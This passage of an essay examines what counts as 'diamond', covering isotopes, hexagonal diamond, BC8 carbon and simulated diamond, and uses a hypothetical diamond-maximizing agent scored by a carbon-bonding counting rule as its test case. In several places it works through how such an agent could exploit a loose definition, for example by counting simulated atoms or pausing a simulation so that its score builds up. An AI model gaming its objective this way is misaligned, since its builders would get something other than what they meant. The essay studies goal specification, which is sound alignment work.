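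Carbon-14 diamond is very nearly a real case of Waismann's example. It would pass a jeweller's tests for diamond, but it emits radiation that no mined diamond does. Physicists discovered carbon-14 in 1940, five years before Waismann wrote.

According to the causal theory, the old meaning already settles such a case and scientists discover the answer, whereas according to open texture the old meaning leaves the case unsettled and scientists decide it. Schloeder tests both accounts against how chemists first dealt with isotopes.

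### Whether Radium G was lead

In the early 1900s, chemists studying radioactivity found dozens of new substances, each the product of another's decay. They named them Radium A, Radium B and so on, but couldn't separate many of them chemically. By 1913 Frederick Soddy, a chemist in Glasgow, had worked out why. An atom that emits an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) moves two places back in the periodic table, and one that emits an electron moves one place forward. Different series of decays can therefore produce atoms that share a place in the table but have different atomic weights.

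Radium's final decay product, Radium G, occupied lead's place in the periodic table. Radium loses five alpha particles, each with a weight of 4, as it decays to Radium G, so Radium G should weigh about 206, but the official figure for lead was 207.1. In *The Radio-elements and the Periodic Law*, Soddy (1913) predicted that Radium G would be impossible to separate from lead, "that is, should be 'lead'". He then mentioned that a colleague, Alexander Russell, had explained the difference in weight by supposing that radium's end-product was not lead but another element that could not be separated from it.

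Soddy's terminology also varied. Later that year, in a report that Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reproduces with notes, he wrote that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty "distinct elements". He called them isotopic elements, or isotopes, from the Greek for "same place". In current terms, they were more than forty isotopes of ten elements.

Schloeder reports that for about a decade scientists used both "isotopes of one element" and "several isotopic elements". He finds no trace of a dispute about what an element or lead *really* was. Soddy seems to have mentioned Russell's view to give him credit, not to correct him. Chemists eventually settled on "isotopes of one element", apparently because it was convenient to keep one element for each place in the periodic table.

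Schloeder uses this to argue against the causal theory. If "lead" already applied to everything with 82 protons, then Radium G was already lead. Scientists ought to discover facts, not decide them, and the chemists after Soddy did nothing improper, so they must have discovered that Radium G was lead. But they seem to have chosen to call it lead, and could have chosen otherwise without getting anything wrong. Schloeder concludes that the word's earlier meaning didn't settle whether Radium G was lead.

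### What the chemists did argue about

In 1914 Friedrich Paneth and Georg von Hevesy, working in Vienna, argued that isotopes are chemically identical and can replace one another in any reaction. Kasimir Fajans in Karlsruhe disagreed. According to Nye (2015), in *Philosopher-Scientists at the Interface of Physics and Chemistry*, Fajans borrowed an argument from an unpublished paper in which the young chemist Michael Polanyi predicted that substances with different atomic weights would have different free energies (roughly, the energy available to drive a reaction). Polanyi proposed that the three men write a joint paper, but they published separately. The Vienna view had prevailed by the early 1920s.

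Chemists also debated for a long time what the word "element" should mean. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, reports that some chemists regarded nuclear charge, the number of protons, as a physicist's property with little bearing on chemistry. Defining elements by it also meant giving up John Dalton's idea that all atoms of an element are identical. Paneth replied in 1916 that if a difference in weight were enough to make a new element, a chemist could create as many elements as he liked by mixing isotopes in different proportions. The international chemists' union proposed a new definition in 1923, but in the 1930s Ida Noddack was still arguing for a system of about 260 isotope-elements. More recently, *What is a chemical element?* (2017), published in the teachers' journal *School Science Review*, proposed counting each isotope as an element and replacing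 the periodic table with a table of isotopes.

Schloeder could reply that none of these people were arguing about what "lead" had always meant. Fajans and Paneth disagreed about how isotopes behave, which is a question of fact, and the later arguments were about which definition would be best. This is largely right, but supporters of the new definition also appealed to earlier usage, even if their purpose was to avoid confusion. They argued that calling each isotope an element would give the word "element" an entirely different meaning from the one it had had for a century. Schloeder therefore goes too far in claiming that chemists found the choice insignificant and made it more or less arbitrarily.

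Polanyi later gave an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that helps Schloeder's case. Nye recounts his point that chemists of the early 1920s had defined isotopes as having the same atomic number and being chemically inseparable. In 1932 Harold Urey discovered deuterium, a form of hydrogen with twice the usual weight. It has the same atomic number as ordinary hydrogen but differs enough to be separated chemically. Chemists kept atomic number as the definition and quietly dropped inseparability as a strict requirement.

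### Defences of a settled meaning

The philosopher Jaakko Reinikainen, who defends the causal theory without added descriptions, thinks the qua problem has a simple answer. A sample has many properties, but one may explain most of the others and why they occur together. Water's molecular structure, for instance, explains its boiling and freezing points and why so many substances dissolve in it. On this view, a word refers to whatever has the property that explains the rest. For lead and carbon, that property would be the atomic number, so "lead" would have covered Radium G and "carbon" would have covered carbon-14 from the start.

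Hendry makes a similar case from the history of chemistry. Antoine Lavoisier and his successors used the names of elements for substances that survive chemical change and whose presence explains how their compounds behave. They didn't know that this behaviour depends mostly on nuclear charge and very little on weight. Chlorine-37, for example, reacts only about 1% more slowly than chlorine-35. When Lavoisier prepared hydrogen, his methods collected atoms with one proton, whatever their weight. Hendry concludes that the names of elements had determinate extensions long before 1913, and that the role of nuclear charge was a discovery.

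This is a strong answer for the chemist's word "carbon", and stronger than Schloeder acknowledges. Schloeder replies to this whole family of theories that scientists could have followed Russell and didn't act as though any fact prevented them. But people can be free to redefine a word that already has a clear meaning. Schloeder also doesn't discuss Hendry's argument for why Lavoisier's purposes favoured one answer.

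The answer is less secure for "diamond", because which property explains the others depends on which others matter. The number of protons explains why diamond is hard and how it bends light. It doesn't explain why an isotopically purified stone conducts heat about 50% better than a natural one, which matters to an engineer who buys diamond to cool electronics. It also doesn't explain why a carbon-14 stone turns into nitrogen while an ordinary one lasts for billions of years. Someone who valued diamonds mainly because they last would have some reason to say they never meant "diamond" to include a carbon-14 stone.

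Another defence drops the assumption that a word must refer to exactly one kind. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field discussed Isaac Newton's use of "mass". Einstein's physics has two quantities, proper mass and relativistic mass, either of which could be what Newton meant. Field suggested that Newton's word partially referred to both. On this view, a sentence of Newton's is true if it is true of both quantities and has no truth value if it is true of only one. Each quantity is in effect a more exact version of Newton's concept that agrees with it in all the clear cases. "Carbon" in 1900 could likewise have referred partially to all atoms with six protons and partially to only the stable ones, which would leave "carbon-14 is carbon" neither true nor false.

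Schloeder objects that this still settles too much. If the old meaning puts Radium G in a third category of things that are neither lead nor not lead, then its being in that category is itself a fact, and scientists who later called it lead changed the facts. The objection is hard to accept, because saying that a sentence was neither true nor false on its old meaning is very close to Schloeder's own claim that it was neither correct nor incorrect in virtue of that meaning. Scientists who then give the word a sharper meaning don't contradict anything. For an agent that has to act, Field's account and Waismann's have much the same consequence, since on either one the agent has to decide on some basis other than the old concept.

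The simplest defence of the causal theory is that "lead" may have had a settled meaning, which chemists ignored because they wanted a tidy periodic table. Schloeder replies that if chemists had adopted Russell's usage, they would have turned a truth, "Radium G is lead", into a falsehood for the sake of neatness, which would be bad science. But redefining a word doesn't change what the old sentence said. Under Russell's usage, Radium G would still have had 82 protons, and anyone could have said so in other words. Schloeder grants in a footnote that scientists are free to define their terms, but answers that the causal theory loses its point if a true sentence is no sign of a fact for science to follow. A causal theorist doesn't have to concede that much, because old sentences can go on stating the same facts after the words change.

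The chemists' silence about meaning is therefore weaker evidence than Schloeder needs. They could have been silent because the word's meaning was unsettled, but equally because nobody needed to look it up. Soddy's usage is more telling, because he understood the matter as well as anyone alive and used both ways of talking in the same year.

### Heavy water

LaPorte takes a position between the two camps. He accepts a form of the causal theory but denies that it keeps meanings fixed. Scientists who study the samples often find several kinds that the word could equally well refer to. They then refine its use in light of facts that the person who introduced it could not have foreseen, so their conclusions are partly stipulation and partly discovery.

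LaPorte's best-known chemical example concerns heavy water, in which deuterium takes the place of ordinary hydrogen. As Hendry summarises it, scientists trained before the discovery of isotopes travel to a planet whose rivers and lakes are full of heavy water. Fish they have brought from Earth soon die in it, and the travellers conclude that the liquid isn't water. Meanwhile, scientists on Earth discover isotopes and decide that heavy water is a kind of water. LaPorte argues that neither group has made a mistake, because the word "water", as both had learned it, didn't settle whether heavy water counted.

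Hendry replies that hydrogen is unusual among the elements. An extra neutron doubles the weight of a hydrogen atom, and heavy water slows some processes in living things by a factor of six or seven, which kills the fish. The effect shrinks quickly in heavier elements. An extra neutron adds about 8% to the weight of a carbon atom, so if the meaning of "water" was unsettled because heavy water kills fish, it doesn't follow that the meaning of "carbon" was unsettled too.

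LaPorte describes the unsettled meaning as a hidden kind of vagueness. Schloeder rejects this, and he seems right. A vague word has borderline cases that lie between clear ones, but Radium G didn't lie between lead and some other metal. Even if Soddy could have confirmed that every atom in a sample was chemically inseparable from lead, he would still have faced the question of whether it was lead.

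Michela Massimi accepts that LaPorte's approach works fairly well for biology, where rival schools classify species differently, but not for heavy water. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) uses "dwater" for heavy water as a substance distinct from water, and argues that the name was never an equal alternative to "heavy water". One reason is that nobody on Earth had a sample to name. Only about 150 in every million hydrogen atoms in nature are deuterium, so a plant must process at least 8,000 units of ordinary water to get one unit of heavy water.

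Massimi's other reason concerns prediction. A useful name for a substance lets people reason from samples they have examined to those they haven't. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that not every word allows this. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, but it would be foolish to predict that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Massimi argues that "dwater" has the same problem unless its users assume that the heavy-hydrogen content fixes what the word refers to, which is the sort of assumption LaPorte set out to do without.

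These are good reasons for the chemists' choice, but they don't show that the meaning of "water" already required it. Massimi allows in a note that isotopic varieties could conceivably count as different substances, and says only that, given the present periodic table, chemists do not normally treat them that way. People have also responded to similar discoveries in different ways. A review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts whales with jade. Experts persuaded the public that whales aren't fish, but when jade turned out to be two different minerals, they let everyone go on calling both jade.

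Massimi's test gives a clearer result for diamond than for water. Nearly everything people know about ordinary diamond also applies to a carbon-13 stone, including its hardness, sparkle and crystal shape. For a carbon-14 stone, predictions based on ordinary diamond hold when the stone is made but fail over thousands of years as the carbon decays. A battery maker can safely ignore that difference, but it matters to an agent that scores each atom by how long it stays in place, even if the agent has no doubt that carbon-14 is carbon.

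## Hexagonal diamond and carbon at extreme pressure

Changing the isotopes in a diamond doesn't change how its atoms are arranged, but carbon atoms with four bonds each can also form other arrangements. The closest to ordinary diamond is hexagonal diamond, and researchers disagreed for decades about whether it existed. Other arrangements need pressures found only deep inside planets, and one kind of four-bonded carbon has no regular arrangement.

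### Two ways to stack the same layers

Diamond consists of stacked carbon layers, each a buckled honeycomb of six-atom rings. Every atom has three bonds within its layer and a fourth to an atom in the layer above or below. Salzmann, Murray and Shephard (2015), in *Extent of stacking disorder in diamond*, describe two ways of stacking the layers. In cubic diamond, each layer is a copy of the one beneath, shifted sideways by half the diagonal of a ring, and the pattern repeats every three layers. In hexagonal diamond, each layer is the mirror image of the one beneath, and the pattern repeats every two.

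In both cubic and hexagonal diamond, each atom has four carbon neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, so the two structures get the same score under the counting rule. The stricter version, which also requires each neighbour to have four carbon neighbours, doesn't distinguish them either. In both structures, an atom has four others one bond away and twelve two bonds away. The counts first differ at three bonds, with 24 atoms in cubic diamond and 25 in hexagonal.

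Cubic and hexagonal diamond differ along the bonds that join their layers. Each of these bonds has three other bonds at each end. Seen end-on, the near three fall in the gaps between the far three in cubic diamond, but line up with them in hexagonal diamond, where their electrons repel each other slightly. Zhu (2026), in *Vibrational spectroscopy identifies the bond asymmetry of hexagonal diamond*, calculated that hexagonal diamond has about 0.028 electronvolts more energy per atom than cubic diamond, roughly an atom's thermal energy at room temperature. This small difference favours cubic diamond, which is the usual product when people compress and heat graphite.

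### The dispute over whether it exists

Researchers at a coal research centre in Pittsburgh predicted hexagonal diamond in 1962. In 1967 Clifford Frondel and Ursula Marvin reported it in the Canyon Diablo meteorite, part of the space rock that made Meteor Crater in Arizona. They named the mineral lonsdaleite, after the crystallographer Kathleen Lonsdale, and attributed its formation to the impact shocking graphite. Early estimates were that the material was about 30% hexagonal diamond and the rest cubic, according to Live Science's *In physics first, Chinese scientists create rare 'hexagonal diamond'*. Also in 1967, Bundy and Kasper at General Electric reported making hexagonal diamond from graphite above 1,000 °C and 13 gigapascals (GPa). One gigapascal is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

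These claims relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, and the resulting peaks give the distances between its planes of atoms. Németh, Garvie and colleagues objected in *Lonsdaleite is faulted and twinned cubic diamond* (2014) that the peaks credited to hexagonal diamond had always been broad and blurred, and that they overlapped the sides of cubic diamond's peaks or coincided with those of graphite.

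The team used an atomic-resolution electron microscope to examine Canyon Diablo grains and a sample they had made from graphite at 19 GPa and 2,200 °C. They saw cubic diamond full of defects. Some were stacking faults, where the order of the layers slips, and others were twins, where the crystal continues as its own mirror image. In the meteorite, the twins divided the grains into domains one to three nanometres wide. Structure this fine produces the kind of blurred diffraction peaks that had been attributed to hexagonal diamond. The team found no distinct grain of hexagonal diamond and concluded that it did not exist as a separate material.

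Salzmann and colleagues partly disagreed with Németh after fitting computed diffraction patterns to published data, including Németh's own. About half the stacking in the meteorite sample was hexagonal, which is a large share to attribute to faults in cubic diamond. But they found no sample, natural or man-made, that was more than 60% hexagonal.

Shiell, McCulloch and colleagues (2016) were the first to report getting well past that level, in *Nanocrystalline hexagonal diamond formed from glassy carbon*. They squeezed a speck of disordered carbon between diamond anvils to about 100 GPa at 400 °C and estimated that the transformed part was 90% hexagonal. Its crystals were only about two nanometres across.

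### Pieces large enough to test

Larger samples came in 2025. Chen, Chen and colleagues heated highly compressed graphite to make a nearly pure block about a millimetre in size (*General approach for synthesizing hexagonal diamond by heating post-graphite phases*, *Nature Materials*, 2025). The block was stable up to 1,100 °C and had a hardness of 155 GPa. (Testers measure hardness by pressing a pointed diamond tip into the surface and dividing the force by the area of the dent, so it has units of pressure.) A separate team led by Ho-kwang Mao in Shanghai also reported bulk samples that year.

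In March 2026 a group at Zhengzhou University published "Bulk hexagonal diamond" in *Nature*. They made pieces about 1.5 millimetres across by holding highly ordered graphite at 20 GPa and 1,300 to 1,900 °C for ten hours. With more heat and pressure, the samples started turning into cubic diamond. The press squeezed mainly in one direction, and the method works by controlling how the graphite layers slide over one another, according to *Hexagonal Diamond Has Been Developed by Chinese Researchers* (2026), a notice from NSFC, the Chinese science foundation that supported the work.

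The diffraction evidence answers the 2014 objection. Oliver Tschauner, a crystallographer who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, explained in Scientific American's *Fresh claim of making elusive ‘hexagonal’ diamond is the strongest yet* that badly faulted cubic diamond can produce most of the hexagonal pattern, but a few extra peaks appear only if the hexagonal order is real. The Zhengzhou sample has those peaks, whereas the analysis from Mao's team lacked one or two of them.

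The evidence that hexagonal diamond is harder than ordinary (cubic) diamond is weaker than headlines suggest. The Jerusalem Post reported that one test of the Zhengzhou material measured a hardness of about 114 GPa along one direction. *Diamond Under Extremes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 100 to 150 GPa for cubic diamond. The range is wide partly because testers have to dent diamond with a diamond tip, which can deform or break. In its own comparison, the Zhengzhou team found its material slightly harder than cubic diamond, whereas some theorists had predicted it would be more than 50% harder. Mao suspects that traces of cubic diamond weaken the samples.

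There is also doubt about whether the bonds between layers are unusually short and strong, which is the standard explanation for the predicted hardness. Zhu calculated that they are slightly longer than the bonds within a layer, at 1.561 ångströms against 1.537, and about 15% less stiff. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.) Published measurements disagree about which bond is longer. Mao's team reported a shorter bond between layers, at 1.510 ångströms, and the Zhengzhou team a much longer one, at 1.691. Zhu found that neither team's structure fitted the frequencies at which its own sample vibrates, while the calculated structure fitted both samples. The dispute is about the geometry of a material that all sides now accept as real, and the material meets the counting rule in full whichever bond is longer.

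It is still unclear whether hexagonal diamond occurs in nature. In *Canyon Diablo lonsdaleite is a nanocomposite*, Németh, Garvie and Salzmann describe the original meteorite material as a mixture of stacking-disordered diamond and diaphite, in which diamond and graphite structures interlock. Tschauner considers the next task to be finding true hexagonal diamond in a meteorite.

### Is it diamond?

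For sixty years, the argument about hexagonal diamond was almost entirely about whether it existed. If Németh's team had been right that every sample was cubic, the samples would still have been diamond. The syntheses of 2025 and 2026 settled whether hexagonal diamond exists, but not whether it counts as *diamond*, which more diffraction data could not resolve.

Researchers' use of the name "hexagonal diamond" is weak evidence that the material is diamond, since pencil lead isn't lead. According to *Twinning of cubic diamond* (2015), the literature calls such four-bonded forms "polymorphs, allotropes, or polytypes". An allotrope of carbon is a separate form alongside diamond, as graphite is, whereas a polytype of diamond is diamond with its layers in another order. Researchers who use all three terms for the same crystal have probably never had to decide whether it is diamond.

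Trade and chemical definitions, however, exclude hexagonal diamond because they require a cubic crystal. This requirement may only describe the usual case, as "natural" once did, since all the diamond jewellers have ever sold is cubic. Hexagonal diamond therefore seems a fair example of open texture. It resembles ordinary diamond in bonding, hardness and durability, so it is reasonable to call it diamond, and I expect most materials scientists would. It would also not be a misuse to reserve the word for the cubic crystal.

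The name "lonsdaleite" has a similar problem. The causal theory of reference suggests that it refers to whatever was in the Canyon Diablo sample. In that case, lonsdaleite is a disordered mixture, and the pure crystals from Zhengzhou are something else. If the name instead refers to the structure that Frondel and Marvin thought they had found, the Zhengzhou crystals are lonsdaleite and the meteorite material may not be. Salzmann and colleagues kept the name for the meteorite material but concluded that calling it hexagonal diamond was inaccurate. Most later researchers use "lonsdaleite" and "hexagonal diamond" interchangeably.

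### From cubic to hexagonal by degrees

A real crystal can mix the two kinds of stacking. Each new layer is either a shifted copy of the one beneath (a cubic step) or its mirror image (a hexagonal step). The crystal's hexagonality, *h*, is the fraction of steps that are hexagonal, from 0 in perfect cubic diamond to 1 in perfect hexagonal diamond.

Salzmann and colleagues work it out from two probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that a hexagonal step follows a cubic one, and *p* the chance that a cubic step follows a hexagonal one. Then

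h = q / (p + q)

*h* is one half whether *p* and *q* are both 1, both 0.5 or both 0.1, but the stacking differs. At 1, the steps strictly alternate, and at 0.5 their order is random. At 0.1, the crystal consists of blocks averaging ten steps of one kind and then ten of the other. The samples in their study leaned towards this last pattern, since each kind of stacking tended to continue once it had started.

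The change from cubic to hexagonal diamond is gradual. Zhu found that energy rises with hexagonality, almost in a straight line for the mixed structures in the study, with pure hexagonal diamond somewhat above that line. Salzmann and colleagues propose calling a crystal "stacking disordered" when the rarer kind of stacking exceeds 1%, and say that this threshold is arbitrary. A definition of diamond that requires a cubic lattice therefore has a vague boundary, unless it is applied so strictly that one misplaced layer would disqualify a gemstone.

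Vagueness and open texture interact here. Anyone who accepts pure hexagonal diamond as diamond can also accept everything between it and cubic diamond without drawing a boundary, while anyone who rejects it has to say roughly where diamond stops. Under the counting rule, pure hexagonal diamond and all the intermediate structures automatically count as diamond.

A maximizer built to make only cubic diamond could also avoid the boundary by scoring each layer separately. Zhu's results make this workable, because the distortion of the bonds around each layer depended on how that layer was stacked and very little on the rest of the crystal. A crystal with *h* = 0.01 would then get about 99% of the maximum score, and the agent would have a slight incentive to repair stacking faults.

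### BC8, the phase beyond diamond

Theorists have predicted since the 1980s that diamond gives way to a denser structure called BC8 above about one terapascal (TPa), which is 1,000 GPa or ten million atmospheres. The name stands for a body-centred cubic crystal with eight atoms in its basic unit. Silicon takes this form when it is squeezed hard and the pressure is then released.

Each atom in BC8 carbon still bonds to exactly four carbon neighbours, so BC8 fully meets the counting rule. One bond is short and three are longer, which distorts the tetrahedron around each atom. The bonds between layers wind in helices and close up the open channels that run through diamond.

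Diamond is difficult to convert to BC8, even at pressures where BC8 is the more stable form. Nguyen-Cong, Willman and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Metastability of Diamond and its Transformation to BC8 Post-Diamond Phase*, calculated that this is the case above 1,050 GPa at low temperature. Lazicki, McGonegle and colleagues (2021), in *Metastability of diamond ramp-compressed to 2 TPa*, compressed diamond to 2 TPa (2,000 GPa) at the US National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California. They raised the pressure over some nanoseconds, gradually enough to keep the sample solid, and recorded its structure with X-rays. It was still diamond at 2 TPa. An earlier experiment at the same laser had reached 5 TPa with no sign of a change, but without measuring the structure.

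Lazicki and colleagues attribute this persistence to an energy barrier. Turning diamond into BC8 requires breaking at least 1.5 bonds per atom rather than simply sliding layers, and the predicted barrier is around 2.5 electronvolts per atom. A similar barrier keeps ordinary diamonds from turning into graphite.

In simulations, diamond can get past this barrier by melting. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues found that diamond made of tiny grains melted at pressures above 1.6 TPa, and BC8 then crystallised from the liquid. Martoňák, Galitskiy and colleagues (2025), in *From diamond to BC8 to simple cubic and back*, simulated perfect crystals and found the same sequence on a smaller scale. At 1.5 TPa and 4,000 K, droplets of disordered carbon repeatedly formed and froze back into diamond, until one exceeded about 350 atoms and BC8 grew inside it. The best conditions for forming BC8 were near 1.8 TPa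 and 3,500 to 5,000 K, and it seemed to form faster from hexagonal diamond than from cubic.

In November 2026, a Chinese team reported the first direct observation of BC8 carbon in *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They fired a laser at a diamond, sending a shock of more than 1.1 TPa through it and melting the carbon. As the shock weakened, the liquid began to crystallise at an estimated 830 to 1,000 GPa. An X-ray pulse lasting a billionth of a second produced separate bright spots, some in positions where perfect diamond would produce none. From the spacings, the team calculated a density of about 7.2 grams per cubic centimetre. This is about twice the density of diamond at ordinary pressure, though most of the increase comes from the pressure rather than the new structure.

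The evidence for superdiamond is good but limited. *Superdiamond observed for the first time, say Chinese researchers* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) notes that it comes from two laser shots and a handful of diffraction spots, that the measured lattice doesn't quite have the predicted shape, and that the team did not rule out other structures. In the better of the two shots, a single crystal orientation accounts for three spots to within about half a degree. The history of lonsdaleite is a reason for caution, because researchers also matched a few diffraction features to a predicted crystal in that case, then spent decades finding out what else could produce them.

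Nobody has brought BC8 carbon back to room pressure. In simulations by Martoňák and colleagues, it survived at room temperature and zero pressure for the full five nanoseconds simulated, but at 100 GPa and 3,000 K it soon turned into a mixture of cubic and hexagonal diamond. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) expects BC8 carbon, if it can survive, to resist compression 30% better than diamond, and suggests the name "super-diamond".

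### Six neighbours, or no lattice

At still higher pressures, above about 3 TPa, theorists expect carbon to form a simple cubic phase, with atoms at the corners of stacked cubes. Each atom has six nearest neighbours, so the phase scores zero under Yudkowsky's rule, which requires exactly four. It would get the full score if the rule required *at least* four. The builders might choose either wording without thinking of this case.

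The FTC's requirement that diamond be cubic would exclude hexagonal diamond, the crystal most like diamond, but include BC8 and simple cubic carbon, which are less like it. The remedy is to specify diamond's own lattice, which crystallographers label Fd3̄m.

Carbon atoms can also have four bonds each without forming a lattice. Manufacturers coat hard disks and razor blades with thin films in which up to nearly nine-tenths of the atoms have four carbon neighbours, but in no repeating pattern. Under the counting rule, such a film is worth up to nearly nine-tenths as much as a diamond with the same number of atoms. An agent short of equipment rather than carbon might well prefer to make the film, just as it might prefer to make neopentane. Engineers call these coatings "diamond-like carbon", which implies that they are not diamond, so ordinary usage seems to show that the counting rule gets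 this case wrong.

Atoms in liquid carbon gain neighbours as the pressure rises, and Nguyen-Cong and colleagues report that the typical number passes four. Under Yudkowsky's scoring by time, an atom in the liquid would count toward the score only while it had exactly four neighbours.

No list of structures prepared in advance would be complete. While simulating the release of pressure on simple cubic carbon, Martoňák and colleagues came across a previously undescribed four-bonded crystal with sixteen atoms in its repeating unit. It satisfies the counting rule, although people have not yet had reason to decide what to call it.

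### Three definitions compared

Someone might instead define diamond by its useful properties, as carbon that is extremely hard and lasts at room pressure. The table compares this definition with the counting rule and with a definition that requires only a cubic crystal of carbon.

| Material | Counting rule | Cubic lattice | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond with mixed stacking | Yes | Borderline | Probably |
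| Hexagonal diamond | Yes | No | Yes |
| BC8 carbon | Yes | Yes | Unknown, predicted yes |
| Simple cubic carbon | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Disordered four-bonded carbon | Mostly | No | Lasts, but is softer |

The definition by use matches common judgement fairly well, but it is the hardest to apply. Published hardness figures for ordinary diamond vary by tens of gigapascals depending on the method and the crystal face, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the best coatings might also exclude some diamonds. Cubic diamond also isn't the most stable form of carbon at room pressure, so "lasts" can mean only that the material survives for a long time.

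### Diamond under its own weight

A maximizer could create some of these phases without meaning to. If it gathered its diamond into one large ball, gravity would compress the middle. The pressure at the centre of a ball of uniform density ρ and radius R is

P = (2π/3) G ρ² R²

where G is the gravitational constant. With diamond's ordinary density, P reaches 1 TPa at a radius of about 24,000 kilometres, a little under four times Earth's. A real ball would shrink under its own weight and reach that pressure at a smaller radius.

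Diamond withstood twice that pressure in the laser experiments, but only for nanoseconds. The centre of a planet can stay hot for billions of years, which gives the atoms far more chance to rearrange. An agent following the counting rule would accept a core of BC8, since every atom there would still count. It would start losing score at around 3 TPa, when atoms at the centre acquired six neighbours, so it would have reason to build many moderate balls instead of one enormous one. Builders who meant cubic diamond would want the balls kept smaller still, so that no BC8 formed.

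## Simulated diamond

Laboratory-grown diamonds, fresh carbon-14 crystals and hexagonal diamond all consist of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. A simulated diamond need not contain any carbon. The computer stores numbers that describe the crystal's structure, and the atoms physically present are mostly the silicon and metal of its chips.

The counting rule doesn't clearly exclude simulated diamonds, though few people would call them diamonds. An agent that excludes them in the wrong way can end up ignoring every diamond on Earth.

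### What the program stores

Physicists simulate diamond to learn how it behaves in conditions that are hard to create, such as the pressures at which it should turn into BC8. A common type of program stores six numbers for each atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. At each step it calculates the force on every atom from the positions of the atoms nearby, divides by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, and moves it along each axis by the rule

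x_new = x + vΔt + ½aΔt²

where x is the position, v the velocity, a the acceleration and Δt the time step, typically about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). The program then updates the velocities and starts again. Five nanoseconds, the length of the run in which simulated BC8 carbon survived at zero pressure, takes about five million steps of that size.

Many of these programs keep no record of bonds. In diamond, an atom's four nearest neighbours are about 1.54 ångströms away and the next twelve about 2.52, so a researcher can treat any pair closer than 2 ångströms as bonded. Other models store the bonds directly. Arbital describes a hypothetical model in which each atom is a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A diamond in this model is a large collection of 6s, each bonded to exactly four other 6s.

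### Two readings of "carbon atom"

The counting rule is easier to apply to this data than to a real stone, because a short program can count the 6s that qualify. Whether the total is an amount of *diamond* depends on what "carbon atom" means. On a physical reading, it means a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it, so the amount of diamond is zero. On a role reading, it means anything that behaves, within some system of laws, as carbon behaves in ours, so every 6 in the list might count.

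Adding detail to the definition doesn't settle which reading applies. Yudkowsky specifies nuclei with six protons, but a more elaborate program could also represent protons and the quarks inside them, so each new term could refer to a physical thing or to its counterpart in the program. Adding the word "physical" helps only if the agent can tell which parts of its model are physical.

Yudkowsky's scoring by time is also hard to apply to simulated diamond. The clock that travels with a simulated atom would presumably show simulated time, and a computer may take days to simulate a few nanoseconds. If simulated time counts, a faster computer earns a higher score from the same data over the same period. If time outside the simulation counts, the agent could load a perfect crystal, pause the program and let the score build up.

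The role reading also needs a standard of accuracy. A diamond in a video game is usually a coloured shape with no atoms, so it scores zero on either reading. The simpler atomic simulations treat each atom as a point and leave out the electrons, although a covalent bond is a shared pair of electrons. Methods that need more computation include the electrons approximately. The counting rule does not specify how much of carbon's behaviour a stand-in has to reproduce, so the role reading also has a vague boundary.

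### Simulated storms and toothpaste

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against confusing a simulation with the thing simulated. In his 1984 chapter *Can Computers Think?*, he argued against the view that a mind is a computer program. He pointed out that people simulate rainstorms and warehouse fires, but nobody supposes "a computer simulation of a storm will leave us all wet".

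Searle argues that a program consists only of symbols and rules for changing them, so the same program can run on any hardware that follows the rules, even a machine made of old beer cans and powered by windmills. The argument is controversial when applied to minds but very strong when applied to diamond. If the same diamond simulation can run on silicon chips or beer cans, running it doesn't guarantee that carbon, or any other particular material, is present.

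Within a simulation, rain wets the ground and a diamond scratches glass, but the simulated diamond cannot cut real glass.

Even philosophers who reject Searle's conclusion about minds tend to accept his point about storms. David Chalmers thinks the right program could have a mind, but he doesn't think programs produce whatever they simulate. He calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. He thinks minds are invariant in this way, but flying and digestion are not. *Causal Topology* (2019), a blog post about the idea, mentions another of his examples: a tube of toothpaste is no longer one if someone replaces the toothpaste with peanut butter, even if the pattern of interactions stays the same.

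Diamond is defined by its material as well as its structure. If each carbon atom were replaced with something else that pushed and pulled on its neighbours in the same way, the pattern would remain, but the result would no longer be diamond.

### Real digital objects

Chalmers nevertheless defends virtual realism, the view that virtual objects are real. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), he argues that they are digital objects, roughly data structures together with the hardware processes that maintain them. His opponents are fictionalists, who think that virtual objects exist only in the sense that characters in a novel do. One of his arguments is that virtual objects affect each other and the people who use them, and only digital objects really have those effects, so virtual objects must be digital objects.

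Chalmers distinguishes being real from being a genuine thing of a given kind, so his case for the reality of virtual objects doesn't show that simulated diamond counts as diamond. Koch's *Chalmers on virtual reality* lists the five tests of reality that Chalmers uses in his book *Reality+*: the object exists, has causal powers, doesn't depend on anyone's mind, is roughly what people believe it to be, and is a genuine instance of its kind. Chalmers thinks that a virtual object typically passes the first four for someone who knows they are using a headset. It usually fails the fifth, because a virtual car, for example, is not a genuine car. By the same standard, a simulated diamond is a real data structure but not a genuine diamond, and the maximizer's goal requires genuine diamonds.

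Koch thinks the first four tests are too weak to establish realism. He imagines people dressed as Gandalf and Frodo acting out *The Lord of the Rings*. The actors exist, affect one another, don't depend on a bystander's mind and fool no adult, yet the adventure is fiction. Chalmers's argument from effects would also fail here, because the effects Gandalf has in the performance are really the actor's, and the actor isn't Gandalf.

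Beisbart (2019) argues in *Virtual Realism* that if a virtual cat is a real object, so is every molecule and galaxy simulated on a scientist's computer, which he finds an implausible number of new objects. He proposes instead that the computer describes a fictional model, as a text can describe an imaginary place. This fits how physicists talk about simulated carbon, since they write that the diamond melted but would not count it among the laboratory's diamonds.

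The maximizer's builders don't have to resolve whether a simulated diamond is a digital object or a fiction. Both sides deny that it is a genuine diamond, at least when the people using the word live outside the simulation.

### Which words carry over

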